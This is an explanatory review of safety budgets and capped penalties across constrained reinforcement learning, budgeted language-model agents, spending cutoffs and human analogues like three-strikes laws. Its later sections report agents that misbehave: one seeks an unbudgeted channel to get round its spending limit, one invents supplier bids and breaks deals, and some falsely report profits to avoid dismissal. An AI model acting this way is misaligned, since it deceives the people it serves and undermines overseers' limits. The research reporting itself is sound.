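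On the pendulum, both versions led to fewer runs over budget during training than a fixed budget did. The planned schedule worked better but needed more advance knowledge of the task. Both versions still had an initial burst of violations, and Sootla and colleagues consider some such burst unavoidable for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings.

On six Safety Gym tasks, a simple Simmer schedule raised the limit on average cost from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Over all of training, the robots incurred 22% to 30% less harm per step than robots trained with the same Lagrangian method at a fixed limit of 25. Most of this reduction may come from the smaller budgets. If training spent equal time at 10, 15, 20 and 25, the average budget would be 17.5, or 30% below 25, so a robot that always used its full budget would incur 30% less harm. By the end of training, average costs were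 similar under both methods, and slightly higher with Simmer on four of the six tasks.

### Penalties that continue past the limit

A designer can keep the budget in the state and choose a different penalty for exceeding it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* analyzes several such penalties. If every run over budget receives the same total penalty, an optimal agent is also optimal under some limit on the *probability* of overspending. If the penalty is λ for each unit over budget, the agent is instead optimal under some limit on the *expected overspend*.

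The table shows how much this choice matters by giving the delivery agent's score for one more job when the agent is already over budget.

| Rule | Careful | Fast | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté, with a score of −200 in place of the reward | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Reward minus a constant 200 | −140 | −100 | −95 |
| Reward minus 50 per unit of harm | 60 | 50 | −895 |

The constant deduction makes the reckless route best, the Sauté rule makes all three routes equal, and only the deduction per unit keeps the agent careful. The paper's experiments used a version that deducts nothing from a run within the budget and λ times the total harm from a run that exceeds it. The first unit over the limit therefore brings the largest deduction, and each further unit adds λ more. With a budget of 3 and λ at 50, the agent loses nothing for 3 units of harm, 200 for 4 and 250 for 5.

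Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, apply budget tracking to tasks that never end, such as controlling a wireless transmitter. Their agent tracks its total violation z so far, which rises when a step falls short of a requirement and falls when a step exceeds it. The penalty for a step is the resulting change in

Φ(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0;  Λz²/(2W) if 0 < z ≤ W;  Λ(z − W/2) if z > W

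The slope of this function is the penalty for one more unit of violation. It is zero up to the limit, rises steadily until z reaches W, and stays at Λ from then on. W is the square root of the number of steps, or about 179 in the simulation of 32,000 steps. Λ is 2 divided by a margin by which at least one policy can beat the requirement. If that margin is 0.5, the penalty for another unit is about 2 when z is 90 and 4 at any z above 179, while a single step can earn a reward of at most 1.

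The added penalty for further harm is therefore highest when an agent has already accumulated a large violation, whereas under the Sauté rule it is zero after any violation. Yu and colleagues limit the slope because their proof requires the penalty for each step to stay bounded. With a quadratic penalty, for example, the penalty for a single step would keep rising as violations accumulated. They prove that total violation grows at most roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

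The agent also gets part of its penalty back when it reduces z, which gives it a reason to make up for past violations. But, as with other limits on averages, safe periods can offset harmful ones. After a long safe period, z is well below zero, and the agent can cause harm without penalty until z rises back to zero.

In ten simulations of a small chain of states, total violation grew more slowly than time under this method and in proportion to time under two of the rival algorithms. The simulation never reset, so the results include what happened after the first violation. They don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the agent was learning about its surroundings throughout and would probably have improved anyway.

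A filter can keep an agent careful after it exceeds its safety budget, without changing its score. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a filter that divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and blocks any action that would use more than that amount. The threshold is stricter in dense or changing traffic. Once the agent has exceeded its budget, the threshold is negative and no action passes, so the filter selects the action with the least predicted risk at every step. The paper's guarantee does not cover this case, since it assumes that an acceptable action always exists. In four driving simulations, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, but the results don't separate driving before a breach from driving after one.

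### What the benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks do not separate what an agent does before its budget runs out from what it does afterwards. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), an extended version of Safety Gym, scores an agent by its reward and its cost per run relative to the limit. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, list the measures in common use: average reward, average cost, cost per step over the whole of training, and the average cost of the worst runs. They object that these measures treat many brief violations like one long one. In their example, two robots spend a similar total time in a forbidden zone, but one stays for up to eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the run. This would show whether an agent persists in unsafe behavior,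 but not whether it does so before or after the budget runs out.

Some newer measures record the size of violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the average excess among runs that exceed their budget. *CRAX* (2026) adds up the agent's cost above the budget over the course of training. On a task with a running humanoid robot, the algorithm that learned fastest overall exceeded its budget by more than 100% on average. *CSPO* (2026) measures how long an algorithm takes to return to the limit, but it counts rounds of training, so a quick recovery means that the next policies were safer, not that a robot behaved more safely later in the same run.

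Overspend measures how much harm an agent causes beyond its budget, but not whether the agent became less careful after reaching it. Suppose two robots each have a budget of 25 units of harm and cause 60 units in 1,000 steps. The first uses up its budget by step 400 and causes the other 35 units over the remaining 600 steps, at about the same rate as before. The second reaches 25 only at step 900 and causes 35 units in the last 100 steps, more than twelve times its earlier rate. Both have the same total harm, the same overspend and one violation, but only the second behaved as if further harm no longer mattered once it reached the limit.

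Milosevic and colleagues plot "violation-depth profiles" against Safety Gymnasium's limit of 25, but the agents they plot were trained without a constraint, so they had no budget to respond to. *HASARD* (2025), a set of video game tasks, changes what happens after a breach. In one task, an agent that carries too many weapons slows down under the soft rule and drops all of them under the hard one. Under the hard rule, an ordinary algorithm learned to leave heavy weapons behind even without a separate cost signal. Immediately after dropping its weapons, the agent has none left to lose, but the deterrent returns as it collects more.

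Comparing the rate of harm before and after each breach would be a start, but the comparison would be misleading if robots tend to exceed their budgets in the most dangerous places. If the robot's state includes its remaining budget, an experimenter can avoid this problem by setting the budget directly. The same trained robot could start from the same position with a budget of 20, 0 or −5, and any difference in harm would be due to the budget alone. Sootla and colleagues varied the starting budget this way to test whether their policies generalized, but they used only positive values.

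## Language-model agents with budgets

Almost all experiments on language-model agents limit tokens, tool calls, steps or money rather than harm, so they can't show whether an agent would avoid causing further harm after reaching a limit on harm.

They still test part of the theory, because an agent's incentives depend on how its score changes with cost, whatever the cost represents.

### Ten ways to score an overspent run

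In October 2026, Lamb and colleagues compared scoring rules for agents built on the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open language model. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent carries out everyday requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. The rest came from BabyAI, a grid world where the agent reads a description of its surroundings and moves around to find objects.

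Each agent had a budget for one resource. In AppWorld this was steps, calls to the apps or tokens, and in BabyAI it was turns. The prompt gave the total, and a message after every turn showed how much remained. If the agent had overspent, the message showed that nothing remained and how far over budget it was. Under most of the rules, the agent could still continue, up to a maximum of 40 or 50 turns.

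The table shows the score for solving a task in 10, 11, 20 or 40 steps when the budget is 10. The last column shows how far each rule fell below the best rule at the same budget in the share of tasks agents solved within budget, in percentage points, averaged over two model sizes and four kinds of budget.

| Rule | 10 steps | 11 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
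| Run stops at the budget | 1 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 7.56 |
| Zero past the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Minus one past the budget | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Learned price for overspending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.46 |
| Penalty that grows in a straight line | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 14.01 |
| Penalty that grows along an S-shaped curve | 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 3.82 |
| Learned price plus straight-line penalty | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 2.92 |

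The learned price works like the weight in the Lagrangian method. It starts at zero and rises while more than 5% of runs at a given budget overspend. The table shows it at its maximum, which is 1 when used alone and 0.5 in the combined rule. Three other rules had gaps between 3.75 and 4.32. Two penalize resource use from the first step, and the third exponentially shrinks the reward for a late success.

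Developers already use some of these rules. Lamb and colleagues took the minus-one rule from the training of the language model Kimi K3. One of their rules that apply a penalty from the first step comes from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The small differences in the table may be due to chance, since most results come from a single training run per rule and setting. When Lamb and colleagues retrained two rules with new random seeds, three versions of the straight-line rule differed by about ten points at some budgets. The S-shaped rule still generally did better than the straight-line rule at tight and intermediate budgets.

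Training taught the agents to use a budget. Before training, the larger model solved only 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 steps and the smaller one 19%, although both saw the same budget messages. After training, agents trained under three of the rules made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had 10 steps, and about 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. An agent trained only to solve tasks made about one call per step at every budget. In BabyAI, an agent with seven turns sent seven moves at once and finished in four turns. This behavior fits the theory of per-run budgets, in which a unit of budget is worth more to the agent when few remain.

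### Why stopping runs at the budget taught less

If an agent's training runs always stop at the budget, the agent gets no training in what to do after reaching it. The agent also appears to comply perfectly during training, whether or not it has learned to finish in time.

Under the zero rule, the run continues and the agent can learn from the overrun. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task with the same budget. It makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If any attempt succeeds within budget, an overspent attempt scores below average, so training makes all its actions less likely, including those taken after the budget ran out.

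*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) supports the opposite choice for models that solve several reasoning problems within one shared token budget. It reports steady improvement with a fixed budget, but with explicit rewards for short answers, the model cut its answers so short that its accuracy fell to zero. Those rewards favored brevity even when the model was well within its budget, whereas the zero rule applies no penalty until the budget is gone. However, the AppWorld and BabyAI agents did fairly well under rules that applied a penalty from the first step. The weight on brevity or the type of task may explain the difference.

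A flat penalty can fail to teach the agent anything, because training compares the eight attempts with one another. Suppose the budget is 10 steps and all eight attempts overspend and fail. Under a flat penalty they all receive the same score, so none is above average and the agent learns nothing from them. Under the straight-line penalty, an attempt that took 12 steps loses 0.1 and one that took 20 loses 0.5, so training favors the shorter one. Lamb and colleagues combined the two penalties for this reason. The learned penalty discourages any overspending, and the straight-line penalty ranks the attempts that overspend anyway.

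But the straight-line penalty stops growing at twice the budget, so past 20 steps in this example, the combined rule is as flat as the others. The S-shaped penalty keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and is almost flat by 40 steps. None of the ten rules keeps adding the same penalty for each further unit.

### Small overruns under flat penalties

Under the zero and minus-one rules, an agent loses no more for going thirty steps over budget than for going one step over. Yet when agents trained under these rules went over budget, they generally did so by comparatively few steps. Lamb and colleagues conclude that, at least in these experiments, the penalty doesn't need to grow with the size of the overrun to keep overruns small.

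This is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. An agent over budget under these two rules earns nothing by carrying on, unlike the delivery agent past its cap, so the theory predicts only indifference, as it does under the Sauté rule.

When the learned price is used alone and is at its maximum of 1, an agent that is over budget scores 0 if it solves the task and −1 if it fails. It can still gain a full point by continuing and solving the task, and the extra steps do not lower its score.

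Indifference doesn't explain why the overruns were small, however. There are several possible explanations, and Lamb and colleagues did not test any of them:

- Training may discourage long overruns even though the score doesn't. It lowers the probability of every token in a below-average attempt by the same standard, so a long overrun gives it more actions to discourage.
- The agents may have aimed for the budget and narrowly missed it. An agent that plans to finish in ten steps and makes one mistake will need eleven or twelve.
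- The agents may have responded to the wording. The prompt told them to stay strictly within budget, and the later messages told them how far over they were.
- Many tasks may have been too short for a large overrun. The largest training budget for the bigger model was 29 steps, which was enough for about 90% of runs by a model trained only to solve tasks. The 40-turn maximum also kept overruns at that budget below 38%. But this applies to every rule, and it matters much less at a budget of 10.
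- The averages cover only the runs that overspent, and different rules leave different runs in that group. A rule that prevents everything except near misses will have a small average overrun.

These explanations have different implications for harm. If the agents were just close to finishing, the result is weak evidence about an agent that passes its limit with most of its work left. If they responded to the wording, a clear message might restrain an agent even when its score doesn't. An experimenter could separate these two explanations by telling a trained agent early in a task that it is already over budget, then repeating the test without the message.

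### Penalties that teach an agent to give up

A penalty for overspending can also change what an agent does long before it reaches the budget, since stopping early is a sure way to avoid the penalty. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task in time, which scores 1, and a 60% chance of overspending. Stopping now scores 0. If overspending also scores 0 (the zero rule), continuing is worth 0.4 on average, so the agent should continue. If overspending scores −1 (the minus-one rule), continuing is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it should give up. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, agents under the minus-one rule generally stayed within budget most often but solved fewer tasks in time than agents under the zero rule. The researchers suggest that the stronger penalty made agents hesitate near the limit.

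*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a small controller model that guides the reasoning of a second model. At each step, the controller receives the reasoning so far and the percentage of the token budget that remains. It then picks one of seven strategies, such as planning, checking or concluding, and writes the opening words of the next step.

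A correct answer earns 1, and going over budget subtracts 0.5 times the fraction of the budget overspent. Suppose the controller has used 40% of its budget without finding an answer and expects to finish 20% over budget if it continues. It would then lose 0.1 whether or not its answer is right. Stopping now with a wrong answer carries no penalty, so it should continue only if its chance of success is above 10%.

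Xia and colleagues' repair also penalizes a wrong answer for the budget left unused:

- Correct answer: 1 − 0.5 × share overspent
- Wrong answer: −0.5 × share overspent or share left unused

In the example, the penalty for giving up with 60% of the budget left is now 0.3. The penalty for a wrong answer at the end is only 0.1, so continuing is better even if the chance of success is tiny. In practice, deviations of up to 10% from the budget are ignored.

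They tested the repair on competition mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens used. The first column of results is for the controller before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate examples.

| Token budget | Imitation only | With plain over-budget penalty | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 31.3% (3,248) | 31.3% (3,033) | 29.3% (3,366) |
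| 4,998 | 38.0% (5,403) | 38.0% (4,549) | 42.7% (5,451) |
| 7,498 | 52.0% (7,238) | 42.7% (5,463) | 51.3% (6,711) |
| 9,997 | 56.7% (8,693) | 46.7% (5,550) | 60.0% (8,200) |
| 12,497 | 59.3% (10,174) | 42.0% (5,814) | 58.0% (10,012) |

With the plain penalty, the controller used fewer than 6,000 tokens even when it had more than 12,000. At the three larger budgets, it was also much less accurate than before this training, so the penalty probably caused the problem. The loss of accuracy is consistent with the controller abandoning unsolved problems, but the figures don't show this directly.

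The repair has a drawback when the model can't solve a problem. The best score for a wrong answer is 0, which the controller gets by using exactly its full budget. When the budget limits tokens, this wastes some money. If it limited harm, the same formula would penalize an agent that failed its task and caused less harm than the budget allowed.

Other developers have changed the penalty. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) applies a length penalty only to correct answers, so that it doesn't encourage a model to give up on hard questions. The penalty could still shorten reasoning enough to reduce accuracy. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty on hard problems but always applies it in full to a run that reaches the maximum length without finishing, because a model could otherwise learn to use up its budget.

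If a length penalty is too weak, more runs reach the token limit before they finish. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trains models to make decisions that require calculation. Without a length penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but about a third of the runs failed to finish within the 4,096-token maximum. With a penalty that began at 3,072 tokens, about a tenth failed to finish. A penalty that began at 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning but reduced accuracy to 52.9%.

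### Does it help to tell the agent?

Xia and colleagues also tested whether their controller used information about its remaining budget. When they replaced the true percentage of budget remaining with a random one, accuracy leveled off at 34.7%, at about 5,000 tokens. When they removed the percentage, accuracy leveled off at 53.9%, at about 11,000 tokens. In both cases, the controller's spending no longer followed the budget. But this controller had learned from examples with different budgets, and most deployed models have had no such training.

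In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested two open models with no special budget training over 5,835 runs. Most of the results come from the larger one, a 30-billion-parameter coding model. In the main experiment, the model had to repair 136 short Python programs. On each turn it submitted a complete program and then received the number of hidden tests the program had passed.

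The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Nabi and colleagues varied whether they enforced the cap and whether they told the model about it. One condition used a placebo, an unrelated sentence of similar length that described the task as one item in a batch of automated evaluations. Each condition had 544 runs.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
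|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Cap announced but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap enforced silently | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap enforced and announced | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap without telling the agents lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task by more than a factor of ten. Announcing the cap raised the share solved by 4.4 points compared with enforcing it silently, but a placebo, an unrelated sentence, raised it by 7.2 points. The announcement's effect relative to the placebo was −2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. Without the placebo, researchers would probably have concluded that agents benefit from knowing their budget.

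The result was similar with a tighter cap, where the announcement lowered the share of tasks solved by 4.2 points relative to the placebo. A countdown after each turn did no better than an unrelated message (58.0% against 58.7%). Warning the model that the attempt would end as soon as it exceeded the budget didn't help either.

The enforced caps end the run, so they can't show what an agent does past its limit, but the condition with an announced, unenforced cap gives some indication. Of the 544 runs in that condition, 121 continued until they hit a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, about 26 times the stated budget. With no stated budget, 136 runs did so. Telling the model about a limit therefore did little to stop long overruns. However, the test software kept returning the results and asking for another program, and the model had no simple way to give up, so continuing may have been the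 natural response.

The experiment has other limits. Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo sentence, and its mention of evaluations may have affected the model. A coding agent that explores a large project also has more ways to save tokens than a model that writes one short program per turn. The smaller model solved 11.1% of tasks without a cap and none with a cap, so it could not have shown any benefit from an announcement.

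Tokens may also be unusually hard for a model to budget, because it can't easily predict how many it will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents at each step to predict a range for the budget they still needed, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. Even after training, the predicted range contained the true value at most 47% of the time. Stopping early in response to the alerts still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs.

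A larger budget can also lead agents to spend more than a task requires. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), all three models tested spent more as the budget grew, even on 72 tasks that they could already solve with cheap evidence. One, a Gemini model, paid for unnecessary in-depth research on 19.4% of these tasks at the loosest budget. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake, rarely paying for in-depth research on 115 tasks that required it, even when the budget easily covered it. Both mistakes suggest that these models don't weigh whether spending more is worthwhile for the task at hand.

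### What happens at a spending limit

In deployed systems, the software around the agent usually determines what happens at a limit. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate limits for each reasoning cycle, task and day. The software should check these limits before it makes a call, because an alert afterward comes too late to prevent the spending.

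The response depends on the kind of overuse:

- Warning: dashboards and alarms tell the operator how much of the budget is gone and when a cutoff has occurred.
- Slowdown: the system handles fewer requests as the daily budget runs low, so heavy but normal use can continue.
- Forced stop: the system ends a session that exceeds its limit on cost or on the number of reasoning cycles.

AWS advises operators to put these controls outside the agent, so that manipulated prompts can't make it bypass them. The limits then also hold whatever the agent's incentives are. An agent that doesn't know about a forced stop has no reason to gamble as the stop approaches, but it also can't prepare by saving its work.

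Some systems return a partial result instead. Nabi and colleagues describe SWE-agent, a coding agent that submits whatever edits it has made when a run exceeds its dollar budget. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) presents a search method for agents that use tools. If the agent has no answer when its tool budget runs out or its token budget nearly does, the software picks the most promising unfinished line of reasoning and forces an answer from it. This guarantees an answer, though it may be a guess. A forced stop or an unfinished edit does little damage in a coding test, but a forced stop could do more if the agent was halfway through moving files or making payments.

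Stopping an agent at its budget does not always make its results much worse. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asks agents to turn their abilities into cheap artifacts that can do the same task at scale. Many of the runs hit a budget of 5 million tokens, so the researchers repeated them without the stop. Some improved substantially, but 47 of the 60 runs in the study, down from 48, still fell clearly short of what the underlying model could do directly. The budget therefore wasn't the main obstacle for most agents.

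Limits can also be missing or fail. *Token Budgets* (2026) documents 63 confirmed cases between 2023 and 2026 in which agents in real use overspent, with the losses recorded in money. It links such overruns to failures like repeating a tool call until it works, restarting the same subtask repeatedly, or retrieving ever more text. In these failures, the agent keeps spending because it is stuck in a loop, and it need not judge that further spending is free.

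A budget can also be too large to show how agents behave at the limit. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), research agents try to improve another AI model by paying for training, data and tests. Each run has $500, and the agent can check its balance at any time. When the balance reaches zero, the system blocks every paid operation and stops any training in progress. Across their five main runs, the six agents used between 6.5% and 83.3% of their total allowance. In four further runs with $1,000 each, none used all the money.

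Meng and colleagues excluded another run because the agent made model requests through a channel that its budget didn't cover. They stopped the run early, after about $0.06 of such requests. The agent had started looking for this channel shortly after the run began, so an empty budget did not prompt the search.

### Agents that ran out of money

No published test appears to measure how much harm an agent causes after it has used up its budget. The closest evidence comes from simulated businesses and from tests in which an agent faces dismissal or shutdown. These record profit, deception or failure at the task, and most don't separate behavior before a limit from behavior after it.

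In *YC-Bench* (2026), 12 models each ran a simulated company, and only 3 increased their starting capital. Failure to detect adversarial clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, and models often worked out a good strategy but didn't follow it. These companies failed because the models made poor decisions. The results don't show whether the models took greater risks as their money ran low, as limited liability would encourage them to.

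*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) could help answer that question. It tested 18 models in 90 simulated years of running an online business, each starting with ¥100,000. A run ends in bankruptcy only on the tenth consecutive day with a negative bank balance, so a model can keep trading for several days after its money runs out. The score is total assets at the end of the year divided by the starting amount, and bankrupt runs count toward a model's average. A researcher could compare the risks a model takes on those days with the risks it took earlier, ideally including some runs that start with a negative balance.

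Anthropic told the Claude model running a small real-world shop that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The instruction gave the model a reason to protect its balance, but didn't specify who would pay any remaining debts.

A model can also behave badly while it has plenty of money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money left at the end. In a competitive version from August 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to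 refunds.

Claude Opus 5 had not exhausted a budget, so its conduct is not evidence of how agents behave after reaching a limit. A simpler explanation is that it was instructed to make more money than its rivals, and its score never penalized cheating suppliers or customers. The model could report problems to management, but it received the same automatic reply each time and nobody intervened.

Threats of dismissal also seem to affect some models. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a model acts as a company's financial manager and learns that it will lose its position if the company keeps losing money. All four models tested reported profits correctly in the two profitable years, but each sometimes reported a false profit in the three years with losses. The models had no budget, but an agent whose run ends when its account is empty has a similar incentive to hide losses, because doing so keeps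 it running.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) places models in a simulated world where they die if they run out of energy. Some models were less likely to follow instructions to fetch treasure when doing so meant crossing a poisonous area. In other trials, agents kept searching for energy together until they all died. The study presents the results as evidence of survival instincts but notes that some models may have treated the situation as a strategic game.

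One published case shows what a model did with no budget left. In a scenario from *Instrumental Choices* (2026), GPT-5.5 managed computing services that had no credits and faced a projected shortfall of 900. Company policy required the finance department's approval before one team could use another's credits. The model reduced its own services to their documented safe minimum, which cut the shortfall to 500. It then requested an extension through the normal process and, when it got no further, left the task unfinished. In another run under the same conditions, the model made a different decision about the policy. The study presents the two runs as illustrations and doesn't estimate how common either response is.

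## People and firms under capped penalties

Tests of artificial agents do not settle what they do once further harm brings no further penalty, but people and firms have faced real limits of this kind. Criminal law, bankruptcy law and health insurance all limit how much somebody can lose or pay. Researchers have studied what people did when such a cap meant that doing more would not add to their losses or payments.

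### Marginal deterrence

Economists have asked why a state shouldn't punish every crime as severely as it can. An offender who sees a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine faces an expected penalty of $100. The state could raise that figure by catching more offenders, which is expensive, or by raising the fine, which costs almost nothing, so the largest possible fine looks best.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, objected that the state also has to discourage offenders from choosing a worse crime over a lesser one. He called this marginal deterrence. If minor assault and murder are both punished by execution, someone already set on assault risks no further punishment by killing. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. In both cases the marginal price of harm, as the term was used for the delivery agent, is zero.

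Stigler points out that the state also pursues grave crimes more persistently, which can keep the expected penalty higher for a larger offense even when the sentence can't be any longer. Suppose a small offense and a large one both carry the maximum penalty of 150, and the chance of detection is 20% for the small one and 80% for the large one. The expected penalties are then 30 and 120. This works only while the offender might escape, because someone already certain to receive the maximum has nothing more to lose from a better investigation.

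### California's three-strikes law

In 1994 California introduced a law close to Stigler's examples. A person with one conviction for a serious or violent felony (a strike) got double the usual sentence for any later felony. A person with two strikes got 25 years to life for any further felony, or three times the usual sentence if that was longer. Someone with two strikes could therefore face the same sentence for a theft as for a robbery.

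Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb*, studied the criminal records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. To estimate the effect of California's 1994 three-strikes law, she compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order. In her example, one person commits a theft and then a burglary, and another commits the burglary first. Burglary was serious enough to be a first strike, and Iyengar understood the law to count every later felony as another strike. On this reading, the first person has one strike and the second has two. If the difference in behavior between such people changed after 1994, the law was the likely cause.

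She found that the law reduced the chance of committing another crime within two years of release by 9 percentage points for people facing a second strike and by 14 points, or 28%, for people facing a third. But among people who reoffended while facing a third strike, the probability that the crime was violent rose by about 9 points. Robbery and rape made up a larger share of their crimes, and burglary and theft a smaller one.

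Even by these figures, the law reduced violent crime. Iyengar estimates that it prevented about 74,000 violent crimes a year by discouraging people from offending at all, and added 21,000 by making the remaining crimes more serious. A flat penalty can reduce total harm if it is large enough to stop people from starting, just as the delivery agent stays careful if its cap is larger than anything it could gain by being reckless. The law also seems to have pushed some offenders out of California, and Iyengar attributes about 50,000 crimes in other states to them.

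The violent share can rise without anyone becoming more violent. Suppose 100 people would have offended again without the law, 30 of them violently. If the law deters 28 people, all of them nonviolent, the violent share rises from 30% to 42% even though nobody has switched to violent crime. If 7 of the 28 would have been violent, the share rises only to 32%. Iyengar acknowledges this problem and estimates that nonviolent offenders account for about three-quarters of the fall in crime. She also found that, after the law, a larger share of people charged with rape were also charged with burglary or theft, which suggests that some burglars had become more willing to use violence.

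Open Philanthropy's *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review of the evidence on prison sentences, raises the more basic objection that Iyengar misread the law. It argues that only serious or violent felonies counted as strikes, so the theft in her example didn't count, and both people had one strike and faced the same sentences. If that is right, her comparison can't show that the law caused either the fall in offending or the rise in violence. The law did create a flat penalty for people with two genuine strikes, but her study doesn't isolate their response to it.

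Open Philanthropy also reanalyzed data from a 2007 study by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, who compared people convicted of two strikes with people charged with two strikes but convicted of a lesser offense on one of them. Police rearrested the first group about 15% less often. Almost all the difference was in drug arrests, which were 31% lower. Arrests for the major crimes in the FBI's standard statistics were only 0.3% lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. People with two strikes also had fewer earlier arrests, so they may have been less likely to offend anyway.

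The evidence on murder is mixed. In the reanalysis, people with two strikes had several times as many arrests for murder, but murder is so rare that this could be chance, and arrests for assault showed no similar rise. Iyengar cites a comparison of states by Marvell and Moody that found more murders under three-strikes laws. Her own data showed fewer, which she attributes to the death penalty, because it kept the punishment for murder harsher than for other crimes. Overall, the three-strikes law illustrates the incentive well, but there is only weak evidence that people respond to it.

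### Firms that can't pay for the damage

Firms provide better evidence, partly because the cap matters much more to some of them than to others. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed people and firms that could cause more damage than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that causes $100,000 in damage exactly like one that causes $30,000. In symbols, an injurer who doesn't mind risk chooses the level of care x that minimizes

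x + p(x) × min(y, L)

where x is also the cost of that care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, y is the injurer's assets and L is the damage. Society would want the injurer to minimize x + p(x) × L instead.

Suppose a precaution costs the equivalent of $2,500 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. The firm has $30,000.

| What the firm pays after an accident | Expected saving from the precaution | Worth $2,500? |
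|---|---|---|
| The full damage | $5,000 | Yes |
| Its assets, whether or not it was careful | $1,500 | No |
| Its assets, but only if it skipped the precaution | $3,000 | Yes |

The middle row is strict liability, under which an injurer always has to pay. Shavell proves that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care under this rule. The last row is a negligence rule, under which a careful injurer owes nothing. Care removes the whole expected payment instead of half of it, so the firm takes the precaution despite the cap. The designer of an agent could likewise penalize a skipped safety check directly, without waiting for harm. But this works only for precautions the designer can specify and observe. In Shavell's model, an injurer with very few assets is also careless under the negligence rule.

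The cap also encourages firms to take up activities they should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

He considers several remedies, including minimum assets, safety regulation and making a parent company liable. Compulsory insurance can also work if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. In the example, a fair premium for full coverage would fall by $5,000 if the firm took the precaution, so the firm would take it. If the insurer can't observe the precaution, the premium stays the same, and a fully insured firm has no reason to be careful. It may take less care than it did when it could lose its own $30,000.

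The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it possible to test the theory. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts had held parent companies responsible for cleaning up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site if they controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. The Court limited this liability to parents that had directly operated the site. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) compares plants in the regions where the decision gave parents more protection with plants where the narrower rule already applied. It makes this comparison among plants with the same parent, and among plants that used the same chemicals.

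Over the next five years, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others. They also cut back by 15–17% on pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more. The extra pollution and the cutbacks were concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, where damage was most likely to exceed what the subsidiary could pay. The theory predicts this pattern, and a general decline in environmental standards would not explain it as well.

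The effect is modest compared with the delivery agent's jump from no harm to 200 units. But the court case changed only one part of a firm's liability, and only for some parent companies. The plants still had to follow other environmental rules and pay cleanup costs from their own assets, so the study measures the effect of reducing the penalty for harm, not removing it completely.

Texas made the opposite change in 2001, when it began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance against environmental damage beyond their own assets. Premiums depended partly on drillers' safety records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) summarizes research by Judson Boomhower, which found that small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the law took effect, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. Some small drillers cut production, and those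 with the worst environmental records left the market, so the law worked partly by changing which firms were drilling.

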